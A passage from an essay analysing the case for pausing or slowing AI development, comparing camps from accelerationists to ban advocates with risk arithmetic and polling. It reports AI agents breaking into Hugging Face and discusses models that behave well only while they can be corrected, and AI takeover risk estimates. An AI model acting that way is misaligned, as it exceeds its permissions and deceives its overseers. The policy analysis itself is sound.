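The same growth causes another problem that Bostrom mentions, called an overhang. When a pause ends, developers may have much more computing power and better algorithms than when it began. AI could then improve in one sudden jump, and society would have had no chance to get used to the stages in between. Critics reply that a proper pause would cover chips and algorithms too, but algorithms are ideas, which are much harder to control than chips. A more practical remedy is to keep a speed limit after the pause, as in Gan's policy, where developers resume at the original pace and use the extra computing power for safety. Pacing has an advantage over a complete pause here, because people continue to see and adapt to somewhat stronger models.

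Enforcement could be dangerous. A worldwide ban needs inspectors with wide powers, and Bostrom fears that it might lead towards totalitarian government. The same critic answered that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This reply is fair as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips. If better algorithms eventually let people train one on home computers, enforcing a ban would require far more intrusive surveillance.

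Bostrom also worries that a pause could bring recession and pessimism, and would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce. Critics point out that the economy has managed without superintelligence so far, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a more advanced AI would help. Campaigning for a pause could also have good side effects, such as winning more money for safety research as a compromise.

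As several of these replies imply, a well-run pause would avoid the problem, but a government has to consider how likely its own pause is to be well run. Suppose the two-year slowdown has a 60 percent chance of working as intended and lowering the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, and a 40 percent chance of driving research to careless developers and raising the risk by 0.2 points. On average it lowers the risk by 0.1 points (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2), a third of what its supporters promise. That saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, so the slowdown would no longer be worthwhile if it also caused 12.4 million more deaths by delaying medicines.

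The form of the pause affects these chances. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until a competitor catches up, because this requires no new authority and ends automatically. But companies' leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military exemptions and rules that reduce no real danger. An international ban closes more loopholes but is the hardest to end.

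A temporary pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Whoever controls the launch may find a reason to wait another year, and so may their successors. In Bostrom's model, the remaining wait gets a year shorter with each year that passes, because the launch risk falls in the meantime, so the model doesn't call for a new delay every time someone runs it, as one commenter thought it would. But a government might ignore the model and keep postponing the launch. To guard against this, the law creating the pause could end it after two years unless the legislature votes to extend it.

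## Judging the claim that AI is worth its risks

People who say that AI is worth its risks rarely calculate a break-even risk. They usually argue from some or all of five premises:

1. AI's benefits will be very large.
2. Most of them need frontier AI, not just specialised tools.
3. The risk of catastrophe is small, or people can make it small.
4. Delay costs more than it saves.
5. If careful developers hold back, worse ones will take the lead.

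The premises about benefits and risk show only that AI is worth having at some point. To conclude that nobody should slow it down, one must also show that delay would do more harm than good or that it would put worse developers in the lead. The policy also depends on whether the premise about risk means that the risk is already small, in which case waiting achieves little, or that it will become small only after years of careful work, which is a reason to wait until that work is done.

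Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, include Barnett and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The table compares these writers with others discussed earlier.

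| Camp | Are the benefits very large, and do they need frontier AI? | Is the risk small? | Does delay cost more than it saves? | Would restraint help worse developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barnett | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it greatly lowers the risk | His case does not rely on this |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large, but spread over decades | Too speculative for a number | Yes, if it takes drastic restrictions | Restrictions would be hard to enforce |
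| Amodei | Yes | Only with the right choices | A pause would, but pacing would not | Yes, if authoritarian states took the lead |
| OpenAI | Yes | Only with adequate safeguards | Not when safeguards are missing | Yes, unless all developers follow the same rules |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Not without many years of work | No | Only if China refuses a deal |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Only if someone could build it safely | No | No | No, since everyone dies whoever builds it |

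### The case for full speed

Andreessen expects AI to improve almost everything people care about, including medicine and education. In the manifesto he writes that people will die if AI is slowed, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing with motives. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI.

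Barnett makes a more careful case that specialised programs like AlphaFold will do much less for health than general-purpose agents that can do people's jobs, because new treatments need a whole economy behind them. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the machines depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He adds that agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefits. If he is right, Aguirre's plan to build only specialised tools would mean giving up large benefits. But the MRI example also weakens the case against a two-year slowdown, because people could keep building factories and hospitals in the meantime, and the cures might then arrive less than two years late.

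Barnett considers extinction very unlikely, partly because models have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety rules. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is an act. He wrote this in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident suggests that good behaviour in conversations is weak evidence of what agents will do when they work on their own, though it doesn't show that the agents had been pretending.

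Barnett also prefers a presumption of liberty to a presumption of caution, and doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise more slowly. But an industrial accident at that time could not have killed everyone. A commenter on his essay objected that if society learns to handle AI by using it, as Barnett believes, very fast progress leaves less time to learn.

### Slowing down without stopping

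Amodei shares most of the accelerationists' hopes but wants to pursue them more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks extra time is much more valuable because the models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from studying them.

In September 2026 he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones. His November outline of a law adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. The aim is to stop AI from building better versions of itself without people understanding or controlling the process.

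Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project how much the waiting period would delay AI progress. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. The company is also postponing a large training run by six weeks, but other research continues, so this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the one for the training run is slightly too low.

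Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives hardly any argument for his claim that care can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that even Anthropic's standards are anywhere near good enough for superintelligence. He therefore thinks the example those standards set does not make up for the faster race.

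OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI may become rather than how fast it improves, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants all frontier developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

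OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that narrows the next word to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, so lower scores are better. Perplexity scores are easy to compare, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in their goals and in the tools they can use. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not said where that threshold is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

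### A long slowdown or a ban

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, not one or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

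The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how quickly safety research works, which also strongly affected the best launch date in Bostrom's model. Greenblatt (2025) illustrates the stakes in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimating the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75 percent with almost no effort. The two cases differ in effort and cooperation as well as time, so dividing the 68-point gap by ten would not give the value of one year.

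Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a careful project would fail with anything like today's methods. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what goals the system will have. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it may behave differently once they can't, and humanity would get no second attempt. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers must get right before it is out of reach. They therefore want a worldwide ban, which governments would enforce as a last resort by attacking data centres in countries that refused to comply. Such attacks could start a war, so a ban has its own catastrophic risks.

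### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did. But they expect that turning newly invented methods into products and getting people to use them will take decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Companies will likewise be slow to trust AI with important decisions, and people can use audits, monitoring and restricted permissions to limit what it does.

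Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They recommend resilience, or measures that help whatever happens, such as stronger cyber defences and better accident reporting. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because one failure or abuse could then do more damage.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI adoption will take decades. Clinical trials have not become faster, which fits that view, but AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. Adoption there took a few years, and these companies build the next models.

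### What each camp implies for a two-year slowdown

To break even, the two-year slowdown must lower the chance of extinction by 0.15 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on how many deaths the slowdown leads to. None of the camps has published an estimate of how much this slowdown would lower that chance, so we inferred every figure in the table from what they say about the risk in general.

| Camp | Inferred cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | Is it above the break-even risk? |
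|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 0 | No |
| Barnett | 0.05 | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | About 0 | No |
| Amodei | 2.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Too little information | Depends on the safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | 1.75 or more | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 0 without a ban, 1.9 if it makes one slightly more likely | Only if it helps to bring about a ban |

For Barnett, we assume a "very low" risk of 1 percent and a slowdown that reduces it by a twentieth. Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which we treat as halving a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey. If the risk is only 1 percent, halving it lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. That is less than the 0.73 points needed to justify the slowdown if AI's medical benefits are as large as Amodei hopes, so even his support for a slowdown this long should depend on how high the risk is now.

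In Gan's model, a one-year pause lowers the chance of losing control of AI by 35 percentage points, and we use this figure for the AI Futures Project. If one in twenty such disasters killed everyone, the pause would lower the risk of extinction by 1.75 percentage points. For Yudkowsky and Soares, we assume that the risk of extinction is 95 percent and that a slowdown makes a lasting ban 2 percentage points more likely.

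Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less secure than it looks in the table. If AI's benefits spread as slowly as they expect, a two-year delay might cause only 1.2 million more deaths. The break-even risk would then be 0.015 percentage points, so the slowdown could be worthwhile even if they are nearly right about the danger.

Accelerationists who accept the survey's 5 percent risk estimate have to be very pessimistic about safety research to oppose the slowdown. If the delay would cause 12.4 million deaths, they should still support it as long as two years of safety research would remove more than 3 percent of the risk. If AI would prevent every death, that threshold rises to 30 percent, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

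### The race with China

These figures depend on the slowdown working as intended, and the American government doubts that it would. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. The Chinese government called the same appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI, but thinks they have a substantial advantage in computing power. Amodei would use part of that advantage to develop AI more carefully while restricting China's access to advanced chips. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

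Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, when America starts with about ten times China's computing power. This is a good reply to people who oppose every safety rule because of China, but it doesn't apply to a two-year slowdown, which would give up far more of the lead. Most campaigners for a full pause therefore want a treaty that includes China. Critics also object to a pause on other grounds. When Senator Bernie Sanders asked three AI companies to pause, Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, called a pause the wrong solution.

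### Consent

Everyone alive would share a risk of extinction from AI, but hardly anyone has agreed to take it. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation is likely to help. Adding up the lives AI is expected to save and cost doesn't account for this kind of wrong.

One reply is that no technology could meet a standard that requires everyone to agree, because a single person could veto cars or power stations. Another is that patients waiting for a cure have not agreed to a slowdown either. Critics answer that imposing a danger on people is worse than failing to help them. But a government that forbids a company to develop a cure is actively preventing help, so advancing AI and slowing it both impose something on people who did not choose it.

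The objection about consent is therefore more useful for settling who should decide than what the decision should be. A company has no authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the public. An elected government can claim some authority to accept it for its own citizens, but the US government, for example, can't claim any over the 96 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and gives this as another reason to slow down.

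### Who gains and who bears the risk

AI's gains and risks may fall on different people. The owners of AI companies could become extremely rich while other people lose their jobs, and everyone would face the same chance of extinction. Under a common test in economics, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require the winners to pay, so a policy can pass it and still leave many people poorer.

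Most of the gains from past technologies have gone to the public. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, while consumers received most of the rest through lower prices. That may not continue if AI replaces the work that gives consumers their incomes. Governments could tax the gains and share them out, which is one aim of the *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office. These payments could replace lost wages, but they couldn't make up for any deaths AI causes.

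A slowdown also hurts some people, mostly the old and the sick. A government could partly make up for this by spending more on existing medicines while the slowdown lasts.

### Developers judging their own product

Much of what we know about frontier AI comes from companies that profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already runs the kinds of tests it wants the law to require of its rivals.

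Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and those who earned as much would probably depend on people who had invested in Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while Enron paid it large fees. Bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to let them in and can punish banks that break the rules.

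Amodei's November proposal answers part of this objection. It would require evaluators, let the government block dangerous models, and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions but prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own products. The problem of pay remains, and a public agency would have to compete for the same experts.

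A conflict of interest does not make a claim false. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and warnings that could cost them money deserve some extra weight. But a warning can also be good for business if it makes a product sound powerful or leads to rules that small rivals cannot afford. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and groups that campaign against AI depend on donors who fear it. Readers can most safely rely on evidence that someone without a stake can check.

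### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That ratio has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 percent the reverse. The figures depend on the wording, since many people choose a middle answer if there is one, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

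In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but people can be concerned about a 0.1 percent risk or a 50 percent one, so the result doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent in the same poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

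Most Americans also seem to favour a slower pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent hold that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about AI's scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. In Pew's survey the gap between parties was smaller, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited.

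Senator Markey's office cites a poll in which 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Of these polls, this one is closest to our question, but it concerns AI as a whole. None of the pollsters asked how many years people would wait for a cure in exchange for a given reduction in the risk of extinction. Americans are also unusually wary of AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

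### A checklist for claims about AI's benefits and risks

- Would AI really have prevented the deaths blamed on delay? Barnett writes that a ten-year delay would cost nearly a billion lives that faster medical progress might have saved. At present rates, only about 620 million people will die in that time from all causes.
- Does the argument address how the harm would happen? Andreessen is right that software is not alive, but OpenAI's agents did not need to be alive to attack Hugging Face.
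- Would the danger spread as slowly as the benefits? Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption, but Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents that broke into it.
- Does the policy buy as much time as its supporters say they need? Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by Lifland's estimate his initial waiting period delays the automation of AI research by only about two months.
- How large a chance of disaster would be acceptable? OpenAI's leaders would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. This compares two certain outcomes, whereas the actual choice is about how much risk of losing control to accept.
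- Would the winner of a race be safe? Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins assumes that the winner can control what it has built.
- Does the conclusion allow for mistakes in the argument? Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain about how machines that nobody has built would behave. A smaller risk could still justify a slowdown, but a ban that might last forever needs much stronger grounds.
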